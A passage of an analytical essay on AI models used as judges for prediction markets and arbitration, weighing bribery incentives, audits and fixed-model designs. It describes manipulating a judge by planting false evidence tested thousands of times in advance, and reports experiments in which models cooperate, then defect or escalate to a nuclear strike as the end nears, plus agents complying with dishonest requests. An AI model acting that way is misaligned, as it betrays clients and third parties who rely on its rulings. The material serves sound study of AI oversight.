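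One of Hall's examples is Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, on which traders had bet more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so it was unclear whether the market should follow the official result or the consensus of credible reporting. A fixed model might also have chosen badly, but traders would have known in advance which model would decide and what its instructions were. Hall argues that such a judge "can't be bribed" and has no financial stake in the outcome. If that is right, the judge has no one-time gain from cheating that future fees would need to outweigh.

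### Who runs the judge and who earns from it

Hall advises technology companies and blockchain projects and works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. Prediction market businesses would gain from a cheap judge that traders trust.

Gensyn, a company that makes software for running AI models across many computers, has built a judge whose rulings others can reproduce. The same model can give slightly different results on two kinds of chip, because computers round numbers at each step and may take the steps in a different order. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes software that makes every machine produce exactly the same result. Several providers run the same case, and the client doesn't have to trust any of them. If their results differ, the software finds the operation where they diverge, and a referee can check the disagreement with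 little computing power. Gensyn first used the judge to settle a game in which AI models bet on the answers to reasoning problems. Gensyn would gain users if real-money markets adopted the system.

Chainlink has tested a language-model oracle that searches the web, extracts the relevant facts and answers a market's question. Such an oracle would extend Chainlink's business from reporting prices to judging events that require interpretation. Its node operators could then earn fees for running the models.

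The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, already charges for rulings that a model drafts. According to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on paper. It now takes commercial cases too. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the training material included more than 1,500 construction awards.

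Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a claimant pays $2,500, and a respondent who files a counterclaim pays the same. The fees cover the association's charges and a human arbitrator's pay. The software summarises the submissions, lets the parties comment on its summaries and drafts an award. It also selects the human arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. Both parties must agree to this process, even if their contract already sends disputes to the association. This protects them better than the National Arbitration Forum protected customers, who were bound by the card company's small print.

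### How often the models are right

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* tested an oracle built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. The oracle matched the official answer for 89.3% of all outcomes, including 99.7% of sports outcomes, 85.0% of cryptocurrency outcomes and 84.3% of political ones. It did poorly on questions that required counting events over a period or putting them in order, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

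Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether using several models helps catch such mistakes. The study used 1,189 questions from Kalshi and gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 the same search results.

| Method | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Three models voting, weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
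| Three models debating before they answer | About 76% |

The vote beat the best model by about 12 questions. If three models were each right 82% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But these models tended to fail on the same questions, with error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Debate made the results worse because confident models that were wrong talked others out of correct answers.

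All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. Kota suggests settling these questions automatically and sending the rest to people. The overall figures imply that the vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. A platform that followed Kota's advice would need human judges for more than half its questions, including most of the hard ones, and those judges would need a reason to be honest.

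The models in both tests are small or old by current standards, so newer ones should make fewer mistakes. However, both tests count an answer as correct if it matches the platform's ruling. When Polymarket's token holders got a question wrong, a model that got it right would be marked wrong. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, but gives no accuracy rate and no figure for how often arbitrators change the draft.

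### Who has something to lose

A fixed model that runs once per case earns nothing, so it has no fees to lose and would fail the honesty condition for any bribe. But unless it has goals of its own, it also has no use for a bribe. The condition applies instead to the people who can alter the model, the prompt or the sources. The operator, the developer and the arbitration body can all lose fees, though the person who makes the change may lose much less than they do.

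Suppose a company that operates an AI judge expects future fees worth $10 million, and a rigged ruling has an even chance of discovery. The company should refuse bribes up to $5 million. But one of its engineers can edit the list of sources, earns $30,000 a year more than she would elsewhere and expects to stay for five years. She would lose at most $150,000 in pay if caught, so at the same odds of discovery, her pay alone deters her only from bribes of up to $75,000. If every change needed the approval of two such engineers, a briber would have to pay both, or about $150,000. The company's $10 million in future fees does not raise these amounts, though legal penalties would, possibly by a lot.

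Fixing the model before trading starts takes this power away from the engineers, provided the model does not change afterwards. Hall would identify the model by a dated version. If outsiders can download it, they can check that the operator ran the right one. If it runs only on its developer's servers, users have to trust the developer not to change the model while keeping the same version name. Gensyn objects to closed models as judges partly because developers can update them silently.

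A developer may have billions of dollars in revenue to protect, but very little of it comes from judging. As with the rating agencies' ordinary bond business, the risk of losing that revenue deters false rulings only if the developer's other customers would leave over one. A contract can also outlast the model named in it. If the developer withdraws that model before a two-year market ends, whoever picks the replacement has the power that Hall's plan was supposed to remove.

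A market's creator could privately test the model, write a prompt that it tends to misread, and bet accordingly. Other traders can read the prompt, but they would have to run similar tests to discover the problem. The creator's stake in future markets has to discourage such manipulation.

In the association's system, the arbitrator who signs the award is the obvious person to bribe. Suppose she receives $1,000 from each case, expects ten such cases a year and discounts future income at 10% a year. The work is worth $100,000 to her today. If a false award has a 5% chance of exposure, the risk of losing those fees deters only bribes of up to $5,000. The risk to her wider legal career is probably a much stronger deterrent. The association has said it will extend the service to higher-value claims, where bribes could be larger, but her stake in this work would stay the same unless its flat fee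 also rose.

### What fixing a model gives up

Whoever controls a model's sources can influence its ruling without touching the model. In April 2026, a market on the temperature in Paris paid out based on a single airport sensor, whose readings contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000, and Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* reports that the authorities were investigating whether someone had tampered with the sensor, possibly with a hairdryer. Even an incorruptible model would have given the same false answer if it had followed the contract.

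Hall recommends using many different sources, because planting a story in a major newspaper is expensive. Small sites are easier targets, since their owners may have few readers to lose and anyone posting false evidence anonymously may have no reputation at stake.

Fixing a model also lets people practise on it. A dishonest trader with the same model and prompt can try thousands of invented articles and publish the one that works. Kota puts the cost of an answer from UMA's experimental bot at about half a cent, so 10,000 attempts would cost around $50. Models can respond to details that a human judge would dismiss, like the date labels that swayed Claude 3 Haiku. A human judge may also have weaknesses, but nobody can test 10,000 articles on one beforehand.

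An operator could normally correct a weakness as soon as somebody exploited it, but under a fixed contract it can switch to a better model only for new markets, and those already open keep the flaw. If humans may replace obviously wrong answers, they need a rule for identifying them, and the people who apply that rule become judges whom someone might bribe. Hall accepts that people will still have to decide how to handle such answers and when to update the standard model.

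Hall is less worried about errors that traders can foresee: "The model doesn’t have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Traders who know a model's habits can allow for them in the price. But the price then reflects what traders expect the model to say, which may differ from what they expect to happen. In the same article, a16z crypto warns that unreliable rulings produce prices that mix the two, so predictability only partly solves the problem. It doesn't help the shop owner and the designer, who have no market price to adjust.

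In its own proposal for fixed models, Gensyn keeps a human check. Token holders could overturn the model's answer, but only with a large supermajority. Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. If the model is right, an attacker needs α of the votes to impose a false answer. If it is wrong, the attacker needs only a little more than 1 − α to stop honest voters from correcting it. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of

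(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

These two quantities are equal when α = 1 − ε, which also minimizes the larger of them. For a model that errs 5% of the time, the best threshold is therefore 95%, and the vulnerability is 4.75%. If attackers could influence the first answer, no threshold would bring the worst case below 50%.

This is a good argument for making the first answer independent of people's bets, but the 4.75% is an average over right and wrong answers. When the model is wrong, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can block a correction. One voter in UMA's Trump–Xi dispute had about 10%. With the error rate in Kota's three-model vote, the threshold for overturning the model's answer would fall to about 83%, so blocking a correction would take about 17% of the votes.

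Attackers can also run the fixed model in advance and bet only on questions where it seems likely to be wrong. On those questions its error rate is close to 100%, so a threshold of 95% mostly protects wrong answers. Gensyn recognises that language models make mistakes in learnable patterns. It recommends auditing a model on questions with known answers before using it, and suggests rewarding people who find biases. It also considers lowering the threshold when the model reports less confidence, which would help if the model were unsure about the questions it gets wrong.

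### One model in many cases

A human arbitrator usually has a handful of cases open, but a model may have thousands, and whoever controls it can corrupt all the rulings at once. The one-time gain from cheating is then the sum of the bribes or winning bets across every pending case. The $10 judge described at the start, with a thousand cases a year, refused bribes of up to about $100,000. If a thousand cases are pending together, that limit works out to only about $100 per case.

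Sharing a reputation across all copies of a judge may not make up for this, even if clients would abandon every copy after one corrupt ruling. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines the same idea for firms that compete in several markets. Such firms can answer price-cutting in one market with a price war in all of them. But a firm that expects to lose its profits everywhere may as well undercut its rivals everywhere first. When the firms and markets are identical, the gain from undercutting and the loss from the price war grow in proportion, so contact across markets does not help deter price-cutting. It does help when the threatened loss is more than enough to deter price-cutting in one market but too small in another.

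Suppose 100 copies of the $10 judge each have one case pending, and each copy's future fees are worth $990. A single audit has a 50% chance of exposing any bribes they have taken. If clients decide separately whether to keep each copy, each copy refuses bribes up to $495. If clients would drop all the copies at once, the expected loss is $49,500, and the operator compares that with the total bribes offered across the 100 cases.

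| Bribes on offer in the 100 cases | Separate reputations | One shared reputation |
|---|---|---|
| $400 in each | Refuses all | Refuses all |
| $600 in each | Sells all 100 | Sells all 100 |
| $40,000 in one, none in the others | Sells one | Refuses |
| $20,000 in one, $400 in each of the others | Sells one | Sells all 100 |

The first two rows are Bernheim and Whinston's case of identical markets, where pooling changes nothing. In the third, the 99 cases without a bribe keep the ruling honest in the one with a large bribe. In the last, the large bribe brings total bribes to $59,600, so the operator also sells 99 rulings that separate judges would have given honestly. Firms could avoid this by treating each market separately again, but clients could hardly keep trusting the other 99 copies of a judge after one had sold a ruling.

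Pooling helps more when each ruling has its own small chance of being discovered, because selling many rulings gives clients many chances to catch one. If that chance is 2%, a copy with its own reputation refuses bribes up to about $20. If 100 copies share a reputation and all sell, clients have an 87% chance of catching at least one, so the limit rises to about $859 per case. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, found a related exception for two players who each get noisy, private signals of what the other has done. With enough markets, their strategy gives each player a higher payoff per market than a single market would allow.

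The $859 figure assumes that each corrupt ruling is discovered independently. If the operator changed one line of a shared prompt, an auditor might find all 100 corrupt rulings or none.

Clients could also avoid having too many cases pending at once. If the 100 rulings came out in ten batches, and clients had an even chance of discovering corruption before the next batch, the operator could sell only ten rulings at a time and would risk the whole business each time. The limit would rise from $495 to almost $5,000 per case. But checking would have to be fast, and some parties would wait longer for their money.

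Copies of a model can fail together without anyone being dishonest. A false document that fools one copy will probably fool the others when they receive the same prompt. Hall wants platforms to converge on a few well-tested combinations of model and prompt, so that traders can compare contracts. That would make testing less work, but it would also make one successful trick worth more, and might make it worthwhile to plant false material in a future model's training data. Using different models would help only to the extent that their errors differ. Chainlink doubts that a consensus among models can remove biases they share, since developers increasingly train them on the same data.

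### Finding a false ruling

Re-running a case with Gensyn's method should detect an operator's tampering with probability close to 1. If the operator changes the model, the prompt or the output, an honest provider running the same case will get a different result. The method cannot detect false evidence, because every honest provider will use the same false article and repeat the same false ruling.

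Finding false evidence requires someone to investigate the facts, which is too expensive to do in every case. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, asks how often such checks are needed. In each period a sender can deceive a receiver and gain B. The receiver can trust the sender or pay for a check that reveals the truth. The sender sees afterwards whether the receiver checked, and in the basic version a proven deception ends the relationship. In the simplest case, staying in good standing is worth B/(1 − δ) to the sender. If p is the probability of a check, deception stops being worthwhile when

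B = δpB/(1 − δ), or p = (1 − δ)/δ

With a discount factor of 0.99, checking the judge about 1% of the time is enough to keep it honest. At 0.90 the required rate rises to 11%, and below 0.50 no amount of checking works.

The encouraging 1% figure assumes that a judge earns as much per period from honest work as it would gain from one deception. A judge that earns $10 per ruling but could take a $400 bribe would gain 40 times its fee from one false ruling. Clients would then need to check about 40% of its cases to meet the honesty condition. If a proper investigation cost $100, this would add an average of $40 to the cost of each $10 ruling. If the bribe were above $990, even checking every case would not be enough without a bond.

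In Lukyanov's model, checks become less frequent as the sender builds a record of honesty. This makes some sense for a language model that doesn't change, since an audit of last month's rulings tests the same program that will rule next month. But auditors can learn little from the record about how the language model will handle a new kind of planted evidence, or about the people who choose its sources. After an update, the auditors should start again, because most of what they learned concerns the old version.

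Clients with no other suitable judge need a threat other than dismissal. Lukyanov shows that a fixed period of compulsory checks, after which the relationship returns to normal, can deter deception as effectively as ending the relationship would. Clients could therefore keep using an operator after a false ruling if they actually investigated all its cases for a while. Someone has to pay for these investigations, and clients who share the cost may each hope that the others will pay.

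An appeal lets the losing party, who has the strongest reason to want a ruling checked, ask for a check. It works best if the appeal judge can look for new evidence. Sending the same documents to a second model helps little when both models tend to make the same mistakes, and showing it the first model's reasoning could do harm, as it did in Kota's debates.

The American Arbitration Association has a human arbitrator check every award its AI drafts before the award becomes final. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes that person responsible for catching the software's mistakes, and cites the association's long reputation as a reason to trust the process. But the human arbitrator usually has five business days after the parties' last comments to finish the award, and approving a draft is less work than rewriting it. Afterwards, the arbitrator can correct only clerical,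 typographical or calculation errors. The parties also agree not to sue the association or the arbitrator, or to call either as a witness.

Courts may still intervene when an arbitrator relies too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for this reason. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious mistakes, such as invented facts.

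The association could compare each draft with the signed award. An arbitrator who took a bribe to reverse the draft would leave a record of the change, and the association could ask a second arbitrator to review the cases with the largest changes. But since the software selects arbitrators for future cases, they might decide that leaving the draft alone was the safest way to get more work. The association would then catch more bribes but fewer of the model's mistakes. To avoid missing those mistakes, it would also have to check a random sample of the drafts that arbitrators had approved unchanged.

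## How people and language models behave as the last round nears

People who know when a game will end seldom cheat from the start. Theory predicts that they will, because the temptation to cheat in the last round spreads back to all the others. It likewise predicts that a judge whose retirement date everyone knows can't be trusted even in its first case. Experimenters usually test such predictions with the prisoner's dilemma, the choice between cooperating and defecting (cheating) that faced two traders in the model of the Champagne fairs. Pairs who know that they will play ten rounds often cooperate for about half of them or more before anyone defects. If judges behave in the same way, a known retirement date endangers only their last few cases.

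### A small chance of real honesty

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that cooperating until near the end can be rational for players who care only about their own earnings. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other automatically plays Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. A self-interested player gains by imitating Tit-for-Tat, because its first unprovoked defection reveals that it is not a Tit-for-Tat player, and from then on both players defect in every round. They prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance of meeting a Tit-for-Tat player but not on the length of the game.

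A judge's clients can have the same kind of doubt. Suppose the $10 judge will retire after case 100, and somebody offers it a $400 bribe in every case. Clients always find out about a sold ruling and never hire the judge again. They think there is a 1% chance that the judge is honest and would refuse any bribe, and a 99% chance that it cares only about money. A client hires it only if the ruling is at least 80% likely to be honest.

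In case 100, a self-interested judge sells the ruling, so the client hires the judge only if the chance that it is truly honest has reached 80%. In case 99, a chance of 64% is enough. A self-interested judge then refuses the bribe 44% of the time, which brings the overall chance of an honest ruling to 80%. If the ruling is honest, the chance that the judge is truly honest also rises to 80%, just enough for the last client. The required chance is multiplied by 0.8 for each earlier case, so with 21 cases left it is below 1%. The judge therefore refuses every bribe in the first 79 cases, and most self-interested judges sell a ruling in the last 21. The risky stretch would still be 21 cases if the judge retired after case 1,000, but it would be 11 if clients put the chance that the judge is truly honest at 10%.

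A $10 fee is enough to make the judge wait, because it can take the $400 later and collect fees in the meantime. But in case 79 it would accept any offer above $410, since it can't count on getting a larger one later. Real clients would also miss some sold rulings, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of honesty than it is in the example.

Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation depends on what is common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone knows. Cooperation can survive even if the second player knows that the first is self-interested, as long as the first isn't sure that the second knows. Each then gains by keeping up the pretence. A published test showing that a model sells its rulings could therefore end the cooperation at once, even among clients who already suspected it.

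A slight doubt about the end date can also help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible once the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. Cooperation is less secure if players only suspect that the other enjoys cooperating. In a second model by Kreps and colleagues, both players must have this suspicion, and even then some equilibria have no lasting cooperation.

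### Experiments with people

Many experiments use a random end, as when a judge never knows which case will be its last. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, who knew the chance that each round would be followed by another. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating pays if

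g ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance of another round, and g is the gain from defecting once divided by the extra amount a player earns in each round of mutual cooperation. If we read the gain as the bribe and the extra amount as the fee, this is the honesty condition for a judge that has posted no bond and is certain to be caught if it cheats.

In their first game, 51% of participants cooperated in the opening round if the condition held and 34% if it didn't. By the fifteenth game, these figures were 53% and 17%. Participants evidently learned to defect when defecting earned more, but only about half cooperated when cooperation could earn more. The condition doesn't account for the risk that a cooperating player meets someone who defects. In games where cooperating was worthwhile even if the partner had a 50% chance of defecting throughout, 63% cooperated by the fifteenth game, compared with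 20% in the other games. A judge that turns down $400 runs a similar risk, because its clients may leave anyway.

As people gained experience, the chance of another round also affected their behavior more. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that increasing that chance from about 10% to about 90% raises cooperation by 14 percentage points in the first game and 61 points in the fifteenth. They also cite an experiment in which people cooperated more when the game ended at random than when they knew which round would be last, although the expected length was the same.

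*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) studied how people play when they do know which round is last. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner and a fixed length of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points a round and mutual defection 39. Defecting against a cooperator earned 63 points in one version and 87 in the other. The table compares each group's first 15 games with its later ones.

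| Game | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, strong temptation (87) | 29%, later 20% | 4%, later 3% |
| 4 rounds, weak temptation (63) | 49%, later 45% | 10%, later 4% |
| 8 rounds, strong temptation (87) | 49%, later 57% | 8%, later 4% |
| 8 rounds, weak temptation (63) | 80%, later 88% | 9%, later 3% |

Most players eventually settled on cooperating until a certain round and defecting from then on. If a partner will defect from round five, the best reply is to defect from round four, so cooperation gradually breaks down earlier. In the eight-round game with weak temptation to defect, the most common round for a first defection moved only one round earlier for every ten games played, leaving aside pairs that failed at the start. Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games using their estimates of how each student learned, and first-round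 cooperation in this version stayed above 80%. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation because they make it worth more, rather than because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by choosing payoffs so that a short game with weak temptation to defect and a long game with strong temptation offered the same balance of gain and risk. First-round cooperation was about the same in both.

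Early experience can push the first defection later, because players must learn to cooperate before they can learn when to stop. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller directly tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behaviour well. In Embrey and colleagues' reanalysis of the data, the first defection in these ten-round games came on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last. First-round cooperation rose from 36% to 86%, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero.

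A judge retires only once, so it can't learn from having retired before. But its clients may have seen other judges retire, and a language model's training text may describe how thousands of repeated games ended.

### Language models with an uncertain end

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated game with an 80% chance of another round, some against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and others against one another. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so when cooperation with it broke down, the human was almost always responsible. However, a selfish player might have done the same, because with these payoffs cooperation can serve a player's own interest whenever the chance of another round is above 35%.

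An experimenter has to vary the chance of another round to separate selfish patience from a habit of cooperating. *CoopEval* (2026) did this and found that it made little difference to models that faced the same partner repeatedly. Models cooperated less when they saw a record of how a new partner had treated others than when they faced a repeated partner. Under this reputation system, a lower chance of future rounds went with more cooperation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Models were also less cooperative towards a partner that had cooperated in the last round than towards one with no history. A judge's stake in future work depends on such records, so these results are discouraging for anyone who expects a good record to bring an AI judge more work from AI clients.

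The prospect of many more rounds doesn't guarantee cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) told seven open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, that each round had a high chance, such as 99%, of being followed by another. It linked longer memory of past rounds to weaker cooperative intent.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found that two older models responded very differently to the prospect of future rounds. They entered models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments alongside simple programs such as Tit-for-Tat, and told the models the chance that the game would end after each round. Given the payoffs in these tournaments, cooperation can be worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

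| Chance that the game ends after each round | Can cooperation pay? | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved almost exactly as the honesty condition predicts for a self-interested judge, and its explanations often mentioned how soon the game might end. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when cooperation no longer benefited it, and it was eliminated because the tournament replaced low scorers with copies of high scorers. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but a difference of 94 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

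Akata and colleagues got a result closer to GPT-4o mini's in a 2025 paper. According to Anwar and Georgalos's description of it, GPT-4 didn't respond to changes in the chance of another round and tended not to forgive even a single defection. Higher fees or longer service would not make such a judge more honest, but it might not become less honest as it had less work ahead of it.

### Language models in the last round

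A known end gives a sharper test, because the last round has no future cooperation to protect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared known and random ends in open models of several sizes. A model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was random, but when it knew which round was last, it didn't cooperate less in that round. Smaller models played the same way whether the end was known or random. The paper's explanation is that the larger model had learned a general association between an open future and cooperation, and applied it without working out what the last round meant.

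Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game. The models knew that they would play ten rounds, and their behavior followed three patterns. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time in the first round and 57% in the last. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% until round nine and then never cooperated in round ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

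Gemini behaved as Kreps and colleagues would expect of a self-interested player with a reputation to protect. Its written reasoning mentioned trust and reputation until round nine, then switched to the language of strategy and defection in round ten. Claude's decline is harder to interpret because some of its last-round defections were probably retaliation rather than an attempt to take advantage of the game ending. The leading models played against fixed programs, some of which always defected, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. Affonso ran only one trial of each pairing for these models, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 57% and zero is large.

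A model that doesn't know when a game will end may behave in the last round as it did in earlier ones. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), games always lasted 15 rounds, but the models saw only the number of the current round. They cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time right up to the end. The paper's first version described this as a departure from the theory of games with a known end, but a later version withdrew the comparison. This result gives some support to the idea that an operator should not tell a judge when it will be retired, though no game tempted the models with an unusually large payoff.

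GPT-5.2, the reliable partner in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, behaved very differently in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival powers in 21 games, some with a deadline and some without. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war.

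In one game the model showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on turn 19, just before the deadline. A random accident built into the simulation turned the attack into all-out war. The opponent had just cited the model's restraint as a reason not to expect such an attack. This resembles a judge that builds an honest record and exploits it in its last case. But Payne used different crisis scenarios for the games with deadlines, so the deadline may not fully explain the attack. The model was also losing, a pressure that a judge nearing retirement might not face.

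### Honesty from training and honesty from incentives

The models in these experiments played for points. Nobody asked them to settle a dispute, offered them money for a false ruling, or told them that a case was their last. The simulated marketplace of Yang and colleagues is closer to a judge's position because its sellers lost business when they lied, but they were describing their own goods. A direct test would give a model a series of disputes, with a fee for each and an occasional bribe, and would vary the size of the bribe and the number of cases left. It would also need rewards that are known to influence the model's other choices. If the same model refused a bribe in case 50 of 100 but took the same bribe in case 100, the most likely reason would be that it had no future fees left to lose.

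Without such a test, the last-round results have several possible explanations. Language models have learned from a huge amount of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, including advice to defect in the last round. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with random letters, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models were reasoning, because games between language models were new and the random end made it hard to memorise a winning plan. Their argument is reasonable for how the models handled particular opponents, but weaker for Gemini's switch to defection when the game would probably end at once, since textbooks recommend defecting in a single-round game.

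A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave as it thinks the testers want. Experimenters can check whether small changes to the wording alter the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes doing this routinely. Its example keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the model's assigned character, the instructions and the format of its memory. Models are also a poor guide to how people would play. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models, and none matched the human rate of cooperation with either fixed or changing partners.

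Third, training may have made some models cooperative whatever the payoff. Affonso favours this explanation for Claude, whose reasoning still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in round ten, but concedes that Claude may not have applied the logic of the last round. An AI judge that really was honest by training would refuse a bribe even in its last case, when it has no future fees to lose, and its clients wouldn't need to pay far more than the cost of running it.

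Clients would struggle to tell such a judge from a self-interested one before the end. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro looked cooperative for nine rounds, and only its play in the tenth revealed what its cooperation depended on. The self-interested judge with 100 cases would look just as honest in its first 79. Clients would learn more by testing a model in staged last cases, as long as it couldn't tell them from real ones.

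A tendency that comes from training can also change when the training changes. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% over four generations of Google's Flash models.

A cooperative player is also not necessarily an honest judge. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector can hurt only the other player. When the shop owner offers the judge $400 for a false ruling, the two of them could cooperate and harm the designer. A model that tends to reward trust and keep its side of a bargain might be easier to bribe. It might also follow dishonest orders from its operator. Affonso cites a finding by Köbis and colleagues that AI agents complied with requests to be dishonest 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. The important question for a judge is whether training has taught it to protect someone who isn't part of the deal.

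### Penalties when the end is known

If a judge's honesty might be only strategic, its clients need a penalty that still works in the last round. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) calculates how large such a penalty has to be when someone reports the same fact over a fixed number of rounds. The paper's example is a household with solar panels that pays for the electricity it says it uses. In each round, there is a chance p that the meter reveals the true amount. Otherwise the household can report zero and pay nothing. The true amount never changes, so the electricity company charges a penalty of r dollars for every dollar by which a report differs from the previous one.

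Suppose that true use costs $100 a round, p is 50% and there are two rounds. An honest household pays $200. A household that reports zero in the first round pays nothing then. In the second round, it has an even chance of paying nothing again and an even chance that the meter reveals the truth, in which case it pays $100 plus a penalty of $100 × r. Its expected cost is $50 + $50r, so honesty is at least as cheap if r is 3 or more. For T rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty rate that ensures honesty throughout is

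r = (1 − (1 − p)^T) / (p − p(1 − p)^(T − 1))

| Number of rounds | Penalty rate if p is 50% | Penalty rate if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10.6 |

Longer games need smaller penalties because a liar is less likely to reach the end without being exposed, but the required penalty rate never falls below 1/p. At that rate, a lie that saves $100 risks a penalty of $100/p, which matches the bond of b/q that the honesty condition requires from a judge with no future work.

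Unlike the threat of dismissal, this penalty still works in the last round. A household that has always honestly reported $100 would save $100 by reporting zero in the last round, but the penalty for changing its report would be at least $200. The company must still be able to collect the penalty after the last report, so a judge that might disappear would have to deposit the money beforehand.

The method suits an oracle that reports the same slowly changing fact many times, but it suits a judge much less well, because the right answer differs from case to case and a judge may be consistently wrong. The three National Arbitration Forum arbitrators who granted every claim, defective or not, would have incurred no penalty for inconsistency.

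## AI systems that expect to be replaced

Developers shut down old language models to free computing capacity for new ones, and they often publish the shutdown dates in advance to warn customers. Anthropic lists its dates in *Model deprecations* and gives at least 60 days' notice for its public models. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, which was 14 months after the date in the model's name. Vedanta and Kumaraguru had put that model into simulated government posts. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its general models, and software can look up a model's shutdown date. GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after the date in its name.

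An operator can try to keep the replacement date from its judge, but an operator that rents the model can't stop the developer from publishing that date. A judge that searches the web for evidence can find it, and even a judge without web access may know from its training text that models like it tend to last little more than a year.

Until a judge receives its retirement notice, it has more reason to stay honest than a judge with a fixed term, because it can count on some future work and doesn't know which case will be its last. For models still in service, Anthropic gives only the earliest date on which it might retire them. That date passed for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2026, and in early December the model was still running with no retirement date set.

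Suppose a judge has just received 60 days' notice and expects to hear 100,000 more cases, earning 2 cents on each after costs. Its future earnings are worth at most $2,000, even without discounting. If it has an even chance of being caught, it refuses bribes up to $1,000, and this limit shrinks every day.

| Cases left | Time left | Value of the remaining fees | Largest bribe refused | Largest bribe refused if discovery takes a week |
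|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 days | $2,000 | $1,000 | $883 |
| 40,000 | 24 days | $800 | $400 | $283 |
| 10,000 | 6 days | $200 | $100 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 14 hours | $20 | $10 | $0 |

The shop owner's $400 becomes attractive 24 days before the end, or 31 days before if discovery takes a week. Higher fees would delay this, but they are expensive. To refuse $1 million on the first day of its notice, the judge would have to net $20 per case, a thousand times as much, and its limit would still fall to zero by the last case. The operator could do better by sending the judge only small disputes during the notice period, or by switching to the new model early, on an unannounced day.

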